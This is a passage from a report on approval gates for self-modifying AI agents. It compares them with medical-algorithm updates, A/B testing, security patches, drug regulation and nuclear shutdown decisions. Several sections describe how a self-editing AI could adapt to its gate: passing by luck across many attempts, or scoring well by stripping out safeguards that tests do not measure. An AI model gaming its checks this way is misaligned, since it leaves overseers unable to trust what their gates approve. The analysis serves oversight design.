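0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 57.5% = 8%,

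more than three times what the gate measured.

One value of c for every self-modification is therefore a poor guide. These experiments support different gates for different changes:

| Type of change | Main source of loss | Suitable gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt or setting | Results delivered before rollback | Lenient, with a saved copy and quick monitoring |
| Tool, file or middleware | Outside actions, and later changes that block a clean undo | Stricter, with a test of the undo |
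| Safeguard | Lost protection that tests don't show | Frozen text, or removal tests |
| The judge or the gate itself | Every bad change it later accepts | No edits by the system |
| Model weights | Unmeasured in these experiments | A person's approval |

The developer has to sort changes by what they affect, because a prompt edit can belong in the first row or the third. The last row has the least evidence. If the developer has saved the old weights, a rollback should work as well as it does for a prompt, so the main reason to require a person's approval is that the automatic judges are weak.

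## Updates to medical algorithms, online services and security patches

Most experiments on self-editing agents last a few dozen rounds and harm nobody when a change goes wrong. Medicine, online business and computer security have longer records of approving successive changes that affect real users. Medical software that learns from data is the closest parallel, because its makers can retrain it as often as they like and a regulator has to decide which new versions may be used on patients.

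### How small permitted losses add up

Suppose an algorithm classifies 90% of scans correctly, and a regulator accepts any update that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the current version. The first update could lower accuracy to 89%. That version becomes the standard for the second update, which could lower accuracy to 88%. After ten updates, accuracy could be 80%, even though every decision followed the rule. Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep.

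Regulators allow a margin because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal, and because an update may be worth having for other reasons, such as needing fewer blood samples. A larger test can let through more updates that cause small losses. Suppose every update has a true loss of half a point, and the gate requires evidence at the 5% level that the loss is less than 1 point. If the measured difference has a standard error of 0.4 points, about 35% of these updates pass. With four times as many test cases, the standard error falls to 0.2 points and 80% pass, because the larger test is more likely to show, correctly, that each loss is within the margin.

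The version the gate uses for comparison matters more. Comparing each update with the original limits the total loss to 1 point below the starting level, but once the algorithm has improved to 95%, an update that lowers it to 89% still passes. Comparing each update with every version approved so far limits the loss to 1 point below the best of them.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, tested these choices in simulations. They judged each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. To pass, an update had to be better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They counted an approval as bad if the new version failed this standard against any previously approved version.

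The study compared six policies. One accepts every update, one accepts none, one tests each update against the latest approved version, and one tests it against the original. The other two test each update against all earlier approved versions and limit errors over a moving window of 15 rounds. One of these, BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 per window. The other, BABR, allows more bad approvals after updates that have proved to be improvements.

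In one simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures switched roles with each proposal. Every two consecutive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, even though each update looks like a reasonable trade on its own. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. In a third, every proposal raised both measures by 4 points until performance levelled off at about 80%. The figures for bad approvals below are averages over 50 runs for the worst window.

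| Policy | Bad approvals, worsening trades | Bad approvals, rising and falling proposals | Good updates accepted, large improvements | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Not reported | 15.0 | 18.0 | 79.0% |
| Test against the original | 0.06 | 6.3 | 16.2 | 77.9% |
| Test against the latest version | 1.18 | 0.02 | 3.4 | 77.1% |
| BABR | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 75.7% |
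| BAC | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 75.3% |
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2% |

Testing against the latest version failed in the first simulation, where it accepted about nine updates and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. In the second simulation, testing against the original version failed because early improvements had put the system so far above the original that later declines still passed. Sensitivity ended at 74.9%, compared with about 80% under the policies that used more recent versions.

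The two strict policies avoided both failures. In the third simulation they accepted just three good updates, but these were enough to reach the 80% plateau. They reached it later than the policy of testing against the latest version, so their average sensitivity over the run was lower, but only by 1 to 2 points.

A fourth simulation shows a larger loss from caution. The developer retrained a model on a growing set of patient data, so most updates were good. Accepting every update gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%, compared with 84.0% for testing each update against the latest version and 82.5% for BAC. Most of that gap came from requiring a significant result at all when there were few patients to test on. BAC's added protection against bio-creep lowered sensitivity by only another 1.5 points. All the policies that allowed updates ended at a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%.

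Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy they studied can limit errors forever without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest letting an automatic gate handle frequent updates while human experts carry out a full review every couple of years. The same arrangement would suit a self-editing agent. The choice of which version to compare updates against also applies directly, since an agent's gate can keep old versions and run them on today's tasks with little more than computing time.

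### When the frozen version gets worse

In all but one of those simulations, the patients stayed the same. In practice, hospitals change their equipment and treatments, so an algorithm can become less accurate even if nobody has modified it.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, compared policies for approving model updates using the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. A model trained at the start to predict deaths in hospital had an average error of 0.08. When the model was left unchanged, its error reached 0.10 over the decade. Accepting every quarterly retraining without a test gave an average error of 0.075, the lowest of any policy. The hospital had shifted the dates in the records to protect privacy, which probably hid some of the change over time.

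The decline was larger in a second dataset, where models predicted the star rating of a Yelp review from its text. The frozen model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. On this dataset, the best policy was to test each monthly update before accepting it.

The case for faster approval is stronger when the system already in use is getting worse. If its performance falls at a steady rate, doubling the wait makes the total loss in performance about four times as large, because the decline lasts longer and goes further. Refusing all changes then lets performance keep falling, even if the system had no faults at the start.

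Changing conditions also weaken strict gates, however, because past test results become a poorer guide to future performance. In the only simulation by Feng and colleagues where the ranking of versions kept changing, BAC accepted fewer than one update per run on average and still did worse than accepting none. Its average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for the frozen version.

No fixed policy was best in all of the follow-up's simulations. Feng therefore proposes a gate that runs several approval policies side by side and gives more weight to those whose choices have recently had lower error. The system can also decline to predict, for a fixed penalty, and pass the patient to a doctor. With the hospital records, this gate moved towards accepting every update. When the simulated conditions changed just after each approval, it more often declined to predict.

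The websites and software libraries that an AI agent uses also change, so an agent that is never updated may get worse over time too. But this kind of gate needs feedback soon after each decision on whether the system was right, so it can't adjust for a harm that appears a year later. It also needs a safe fallback when it declines. A doctor can take over a scan, but an agent halfway through changing a database may have no safe place to stop.

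### Approving the plan instead of each change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has usually authorised medical algorithms in a fixed form and required a new submission for significant changes. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has also allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

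According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), such a plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider changes that software installs automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those may go. A manufacturer will probably need a new submission to make a listed change without following the agreed test method, or to make most changes to the plan itself.

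The law also gives some protection against bio-creep. The FDA authorises many devices by comparing them with one already on the market. If that device has been changed under a plan, the law requires the manufacturer to use the version from before those changes. But the FDA accepts a changed version as a comparison once it has cleared that version in a later submission. Small losses could therefore still accumulate across full reviews, though much more slowly than across monthly updates.

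One company has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* says that the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device, and that the company had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. The two comparisons protect against a slow decline from the original and against losing recent gains.

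Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and say the barriers are still unknown. The figure doesn't show how many good updates the rules have prevented, since some manufacturers may not have intended to make any.

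One likely barrier is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, which discusses a similar proposal for the European Union, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them. It adds that the paperwork and cost of approving changes lead many manufacturers to sell a version that never changes.

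The harm from those frozen versions is hard to see. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because nobody has to report it. A regulator will therefore hear about an update that injures a patient, but not about diagnoses missed because nobody updated an old version.

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Congress had asked the agency whether it needed new powers to monitor devices after approval. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess and monitor them.

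For a self-modifying system, people could approve a plan once, covering the permitted kinds of change and the gate each must pass, instead of examining every candidate change. This works best for routine changes such as retraining on new data, and badly for an AI that is valuable because it finds changes nobody thought of. A plan broad enough to cover those changes would set few limits on what the AI may do, while under a narrow plan a human would still have to review them all.

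### What thousands of product tests imply

Online companies test far more changes than medical manufacturers do, and they can measure the results on millions of people within days. Their records show how the effects of changes are distributed, and that distribution determines how strict a test should be.

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a thousand experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Most ideas had tiny effects, but the best 2% produced about three quarters of the total gain. A distribution like this has fat tails, meaning that extreme results are much more common than under a bell curve.

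They show that fat tails favour testing more ideas on fewer users each. Suppose a company has enough users for one long test or four short ones, and a short test has twice the measurement error. In the first case below, one idea in five gains 1 and the rest lose 1. In the second, one in fifty gains 10 and the rest lose 0.5. If the long test has a standard error of 1 and the company uses the best cutoff each time, the average total gains are:

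| Kind of ideas | One long test | Four short tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary successes | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rare, large successes | 0.20 | 0.79 |

A short test is enough to spot a gain of 10, so the company does better by testing four times as many ideas. This is a reason to avoid long tests, but a demanding cutoff is still useful. In the four short tests of the second case, a 5% significance test would still gain 0.74. A greedy gate would gain only 0.01, because the small losses it lets through would cancel almost all of the benefit from the rare successes.

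In the earlier calculation for Netflix, Sudijono and colleagues favoured a much more lenient cutoff. In the bell-curve model, a cutoff near 0.5 is right when the average idea has no effect. When the average idea is slightly harmful and most of the value comes from a few large successes, a strict cutoff loses very little of that value.

Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments run by a wider range of companies on a commercial testing platform. They estimated that about 70% of the changes had no effect. Of the results significant at the 5% level, 18% to 25% were false positives, as were 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level.

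These rates are high mainly because so many of the ideas tested are useless. In 100 tests at the 5% level, 70 useless changes produce 3.5 significant results by chance. If those make up a fifth of all significant results, the other 14 are real. On these rounded figures, the test also misses 16 of the 30 changes that have a real effect, and a stricter level would miss more of them while reducing the false results. Berman and Van den Bulte instead recommend testing several versions of a change in two stages, with the best versions from the first stage going on to the second.

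Even a change that has no effect can do harm if a team believes it solved the problem and stops looking for something better.

The effects of agents' self-edits may be distributed similarly. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, one accepted edit could produce nearly all of the available gain, although the planted faults made this more likely. If the same holds in ordinary use, a developer should screen many candidates briefly and keep a firm cutoff. But an online company gets new users every day, while an agent often has only a few dozen tasks with known answers. The company can also measure clicks and sales directly, whereas an agent's test score may not show whether an edit has weakened a safeguard.

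### When to install a security patch

Delaying a security patch and installing a faulty one can both do serious damage. Attackers can use a publicly known hole until a company installs the patch, but a fault in the patch may stop the company's computers from working.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared the risk of installing a faulty patch with the risk of an attack on an unpatched computer. The risk from the patch falls after its release, because other users find the faults and the supplier corrects them, while the risk of attack grows. The best time to install is when another day's wait would add more risk of attack than it removes from the patch. From records of past vulnerabilities and patches, they found that the best times were about 10 and 30 days after release.

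How long a company should wait before installing a security patch depends heavily on how likely an attack is. Suppose a new patch has a 10% chance of a serious fault, other users' experience halves that chance every ten days, and a successful attack does as much damage as a faulty patch. If the chance of such an attack is 0.1% a day, the best wait is about 28 days. If it is 0.5% a day, the best wait is about five days. Above about 0.7% a day, the company should install the patch immediately.

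Attackers have become much faster since 2002. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Many users installed patches too late even when attackers were slower. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, followed 1,593 vulnerabilities on 8.4 million computers and found that typically at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had been patched by the time attackers had a working method of attack.

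*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) estimated which of 350 campaigns by skilled hacking groups between 2008 and 2020 would have succeeded against companies with different update habits. A company that waited one month to install each update had 4.9 times the odds of a break-in compared with one that installed updates immediately. With a three-month wait, the odds were 9.1 times as high.

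They also found that a company could install only the updates that fix publicly known holes, which make up 12% of all updates, with no significant change in its odds of a break-in. It could then spend its testing time on those updates alone. For a self-modifying system, this suggests a fast approval route for repairs to known, harmful faults and a slower one for optional improvements.

The opposite failure happened on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent customers' Windows computers a faulty file meant to help its Falcon software detect new methods of attack. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, the file used 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, the computer crashed. An automatic checker should have caught the mismatch but missed it because of a separate fault.

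CrowdStrike withdrew the file and restored the old version after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not start properly, so they couldn't download the corrected file, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

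CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the crashes from its faulty July 2024 update without a month of review. If it had sent the file to 1% of its customers and waited an hour, the fault would have crashed roughly 85,000 computers instead of about 8.5 million. An hour is less than 1% of the five days attackers took, on average, to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability in 2023. CrowdStrike now releases updates in stages.

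The company had also sorted its changes by type. It tested new versions of the Falcon program thoroughly and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Detection files had been judged low-risk because they contained no program code, so they went through a lighter check and reached everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to wait. An approval process that treats an agent's prompt edits as harmless could fail in the same way.

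A company that waits ten days to install a security patch learns from the thousands of others that installed it sooner. Usually nobody else is running an AI agent's latest modification to itself, so holding it in a queue for ten days produces no information. The developer has to gather the evidence, either through a limited trial or by running the modified version alongside the current one without letting the modified version act.

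### Committees that approve software changes

Many companies send software changes for approval to someone outside the team that wrote them, either a manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed tens of thousands of software workers about how their teams release changes and what happens afterwards.

In the early results, reported in *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), teams that needed external approval released changes less often and took longer to get each one into use and to recover from failures. Their changes were no less likely to fail. DORA's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that organisations with a formal external approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no evidence that the process was associated with fewer failures.

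These correlations come from what people said about their own workplaces. A company may have set up a board because its software was fragile or its failures were expensive, in which case the board could be preventing harm that the comparison doesn't show. The surveys also count how many changes fail, so a board that prevented one disaster a decade would appear to make no difference.

The 2019 report describes a plausible reason why boards could do harm. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them together. If a board approves 20 changes once a month and each has a 5% chance of a fault, there is a 64% chance that the release contains at least one fault, and the team must then find which change caused it. A team that releases one change a day can expect the same number of faults but can trace each one more easily. A self-editing agent would face the same difficulty if its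 edits waited for a weekly human review.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automatic tests to catch faults early. This depends on the colleague understanding the change and having time to read it. When an AI produces hundreds of changes a day, the reviewer may lack both the understanding and the time, and their approval could become as much of a formality as approval by a board outside the team.

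### A proposer that adapts to the gate

In each of these fields, the people who propose changes respond to the rules for approving them. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) measured this on a platform where experimenters could check their results every day. More than half of them stopped a test when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. In those tests, the share of false results rose from 33% to about 40%. The researchers estimated that each false result lost the company about 2% in performance, assuming that teams then stopped looking for better ideas.

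Medical manufacturers have reasons to adapt too. Feng and colleagues note that drug and device makers have used changes with no benefit to extend patents and make it harder for competitors to compare products. Their simulations therefore let the developer see earlier decisions and propose any change, even a harmful one. The error limits of BAC and BABR still hold because both test each update on patient data collected after the developer proposed it, so the developer can't have fitted the update to that data.

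That protection is the hardest to copy for self-modifying AI, which usually has to reuse its test tasks. Hiding the scores, as in the gate by Sun and colleagues, is a partial substitute. It doesn't help with a change that scores well by removing something the tests don't measure, and an AI that searches for whatever passes will find such changes even if nobody intends it to.

An AI also adapts much faster than people do, so it gets more chances to pass by luck. A product team might need a year to build and test a dozen versions of a feature, whereas an agent can write a dozen versions of a prompt in a few minutes. A gate that works well for people can therefore fail on its first day with an AI unless it limits or accounts for the number of attempts.

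## Drugs, vaccines and nuclear power: the measured cost of too much caution

Economists and doctors have argued for decades about whether regulators approve new drugs too slowly. To measure the harm from caution, they have to estimate what would have happened under a laxer rule, and most of their disputes are about that estimate.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

From 1938, a US drug company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. A 1962 law ended this automatic approval, gave the FDA control over tests on people, and required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked.

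Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the US market because the manufacturer hadn't tested it adequately. But companies could still hand out unapproved drugs for research, with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, including 624 reported to be pregnant, and ten babies had deformities as a result, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

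In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16 (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). He modelled how the number had followed demand from 1948 to 1962, predicted the number for later years, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

The harm from losing 25 drugs a year depends on whether they would have worked. If companies had been misleading doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, sales should have dropped as the doctors learned the truth, but Peltzman found little sign of this. He concluded that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million in missing drugs and information, and another $50 million in higher prices. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

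The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman said that his analysis didn't depend on such a list, since it also covered drugs that nobody had developed. He still mentioned two British heart drugs. One of them, practolol, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

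A more serious problem is that Peltzman blamed the law for the entire fall. After thalidomide, companies and doctors might have become more careful anyway, and chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used Britain as a comparison in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. British companies faced the same changes, but didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971.

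Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues deliberately assumed that regulation had caused none of the British fall. They still estimated that the US law had multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. The law therefore had a large cost, but probably less than Peltzman calculated.

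Peltzman's dollar figures also leave out safety. He thought the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor delayed any extraordinary treatment. He suggested, more tentatively, that a higher risk of tragedies like thalidomide would be worth accepting if major advances arrived sooner.

### Faster reviews and Vioxx

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines in return. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm at no more than about 56,000 years of life, even if the scheme caused all the damage from drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons.

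One of those drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The estimate of 56,000 life-years relied on side effects that people had reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues used patients' medical records instead, and estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. About 44% of such cases are fatal, so even the lower figure implies nearly 39,000 deaths. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 life-years, about twice the highest estimate of the life-years saved by faster reviews.

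Another FDA official dismissed those deaths as the product of a mathematical model. Even if the estimate is right, a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx on the same evidence, in which case the faster reviews didn't cause the deaths. But the example shows that an estimate of this kind can depend heavily on a single drug, because a study that left out the worst approval of the decade would reach the opposite conclusion.

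Caution is harder to defend when there is little left to find out. Generic drugs are copies of medicines that doctors have prescribed for years, so the FDA mainly has to check that the copy is equivalent and that the company can make it properly. In 2015, the median approval still took 42 months. Mulligan cites FDA figures showing that a single generic sold for only 6% less than the branded drug, but with two generics on the market the discount was 48%. From 2017, the FDA approved about 73 generics a month, up from 54. Prescription prices then fell 1.5% relative to other prices over two years, after rising 3.7% in the previous two. Changes in public health insurance may explain part of that fall.

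### A different limit for each disease

Drug trials usually limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate which limit would do the least harm for each disease. An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method:

1. Assume that a new drug either works by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, and that both are equally likely.
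2. Score the harm per patient from approving a useless drug, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). US data on injuries from medical treatment give 0.07.
3. Score the harm per patient from rejecting a drug that works. This is the severity of the disease, calculated from the deaths and disability it causes.
4. Add the harm from the trial itself. Some participants may take a useless drug, and each extra participant delays a good drug for everyone.
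5. Choose the size of the trial and the cutoff for approval that together give the lowest expected harm.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Cirrhosis of the liver | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patients | 23,000 | 78,000 | 3.7 million |
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Participants in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 1,300 | 2,414 |
| Best limit on approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
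| Chance of approving a drug that works | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.2% |

The 2019 article gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The standard limit is therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer in trials of this size, and half of the drugs work. The FDA would approve about 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones with the 27.9% limit, compared with about 40 good ones and one useless one with the 2.5% limit. The looser limit is better in this model because rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, the same comparison as in the break-even condition.

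The exact limit depends heavily on the assumptions, however:

| Assumption for pancreatic cancer | Best limit |
|---|---|
| As above | 27.9% |
| 60% of drugs work, instead of 50% | 51.2% |
| 25% of drugs work | About 9% |
| Each extra participant causes a tenth as much delay | About 4.6% |
| A drug that works removes a tenth of the disease's burden | About 3.6% |

Montazerhodjat and Lo report the 60% result, and the rows below it follow from their formulas. The last row is probably the most important. The method counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a drug, although the drug in the model improves patients' results only slightly. With a more modest benefit, the best limit for one of the deadliest cancers is close to the usual 2.5%. The case for a looser test for a deadly disease with no good treatment is still sound, but the 28% figure holds only for a drug that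 does far more good than most.

The FDA has more information than anyone else about which kinds of drug tend to work, so it could replace the 50% with a better estimate. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's draft guidance on Bayesian trials describes such a starting probability as information from before the study, and prefers this to calling it a subjective belief.

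A single average for side effects also can't represent a drug like thalidomide, a sedative that can cause severe birth defects. The harm from wrongly approving such a drug is far greater than 0.07 and the harm from wrongly rejecting it is tiny, so the same method would recommend a very strict test.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) investigated blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. There were 15 cases of deep vein clots and 22 of lung clots among more than 17 million people vaccinated in the EU and Britain. By March 16, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later, the EMA declared the vaccine safe and said its benefits outweighed its risks. Most of the countries soon resumed using it.

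The number of deaths from such a pause depends mainly on who is waiting. Suppose one million people wait an extra week for a vaccine that prevents 80% of deaths from COVID-19. If 50 in a million unvaccinated people die of the disease each week, the delay causes 40 deaths. If they are young and only one in a million would die, it causes about one. Both figures exclude deaths among people they infect in the meantime.

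The clotting risk was real, but it came from a much rarer condition that combines clots with a low platelet count. By the end of March, Britain had recorded 79 cases and 19 deaths after about 20 million doses, or roughly one death per million doses. A week's delay therefore probably caused many more deaths among older people than it could have prevented, though the two numbers were close for young adults.

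Regulators eventually adopted a narrower rule. In April, Britain began offering people under 30 an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine, and it later raised the age to 40. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre had estimated that, when infections were low, giving the AstraZeneca vaccine to 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 cases of serious harm from clots. For 100,000 people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 cases of harm. The evidence justified a restriction for young people who could get another vaccine, but not a pause for everyone. Much of that evidence came from Britain, which had kept using the vaccine.

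Some people feared that the pause would put the public off vaccines in general. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension, but that most of the effect soon disappeared. Trust might have suffered more if governments had not paused and people had then learned of the rare clots, but a study of the weeks around the suspension can't test that.

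People waiting for an approved treatment may also use untested and possibly dangerous remedies, and Mulligan argues that a full estimate has to include those risks.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan then shut down its other reactors for safety checks, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

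Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that those prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. They measured how much less electricity people used as prices rose, and then how many more people died in very cold weather, when heating protects health. The evacuation around the plant had led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, and nobody had died directly from radiation. They concluded that the decision to stop nuclear power had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

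We can't tell from that comparison whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the accident had already happened and closing other plants couldn't undo it. The benefit of the shutdown was a lower chance of another accident. If a second accident would have killed 10,000 people, it would have needed about a 13% chance of happening in those four years for the shutdown to prevent as many deaths as it caused in the 21 cities. Few engineers would put the risk that high, so the shutdown may still have caused more deaths than it prevented. But the break-even chance would be much lower for a much worse accident near a large city, and the study didn't estimate how likely another accident was or how many people it would kill. The abstract of a later version leaves out the comparison with the accident.

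The effect of prices is also hard to separate from everything else that changed in 2011. The government asked people to save electricity, most strongly where supplies were shortest, and some households may have turned down their heating for that reason, whatever the price. The shutdown would still have caused any resulting deaths, but cheaper electricity might not have prevented them. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution that fossil fuels caused.

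Even if the estimate is correct, Japan had more than two choices. It could have kept the reactors closed and paid for people's heating in cold weather, or restarted the safest plants first.

### Why approvers lean towards rejection

When a regulator delays a good drug, some people die who would otherwise have lived. Usually nobody can identify them, since their deaths appear only as a difference between two statistics, whereas reporters can find the patients injured by a harmful drug that the regulator approved.

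Politicians respond to the victims they can see. Seidman quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as saying that the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history into a failure to approve a new drug. Schmidt said hearings to criticise approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the FDA hadn't tried to count them. A congressional staff member told Seidman that hearings were pointless without press coverage, which an injured patient attracts much more easily than a delayed drug.

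Suppose people blame an approver for 90% of the harm from bad approvals and 5% of the harm from bad rejections. If the two errors are equally harmful, the approver has reason to treat a bad approval as 18 times as bad. In the first break-even example, the approver would then do better with the tighter gate, even though the looser one would be better for the public.

One cautious official can delay a whole class of drugs. The FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official who could block them distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and the United States drug by drug and argued that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. His comparison persuaded the FDA more than Peltzman's economics had, because it concerned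 particular drugs and patients. By 1974, Wardell thought the agency had improved markedly.

The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that drug companies pushed the agency a thousand times harder than consumer groups did. Victims of delay can also make themselves visible if they know which treatment they are waiting for, as people with AIDS did by protesting outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988.

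An engineer who approves an AI's changes to itself may face the same imbalance, because the failures from a bad edit are recorded but the benefits lost by rejecting a good one aren't. But an AI company also loses sales when it is slow, so its managers may lean towards approval even if the engineer doesn't. Peltzman had to guess at the value of drugs that nobody had made. The company can measure its own bias in a way that the FDA can't, by saving the candidates it rejects and later running a random sample of them on fresh tasks to see how many were better than the version it kept.

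### Applying these estimates to AI

People usually pick cases like these after they know how things turned out, which can make caution look worse than it is. Suppose a regulator pauses 20 products, and each pause leads to 40 deaths. Nineteen of the products are safe, and the other would have killed 1,000 people. The pauses cause 800 deaths and prevent 1,000, so the policy saves 200 lives overall. Yet 19 out of 20 case studies would find that a pause caused deaths and prevented none. Studying only famous disasters such as thalidomide creates the opposite bias. Peltzman's comparison of whole periods avoids some of this problem, as does the approach of Grabowski and colleagues, but a few years of data may not include the rare disaster that a strict rule exists to prevent.

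The losses in these cases also had limits. Vioxx may have killed tens of thousands of people, but it could harm only those who took it, and new patients were safe from it once Merck withdrew it. None of these estimates includes a mistake that no one could later correct. They are therefore a better guide to ordinary changes in an AI's prompts and tools than to a change that might let it escape human control.

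An AI that modifies itself can help design and evaluate its next modification, which a drug can't do for the next drug. Both accepted and rejected changes therefore affect later rounds, so figures from medicine could understate the harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a change.

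## What AI companies' approvals, pauses and reversals show

AI companies also have to approve or reject changes to their systems, and a few of these decisions are now public. Most concern a new model or a training run that people planned, not a change that an AI proposed making to itself, so they are only partly relevant to self-modification. But the companies face much the same problem, because tests cover only some of what matters and waiting delays any improvement. The overlap is also growing as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimates that AI does about a quarter of the company's research.

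### An update that users liked

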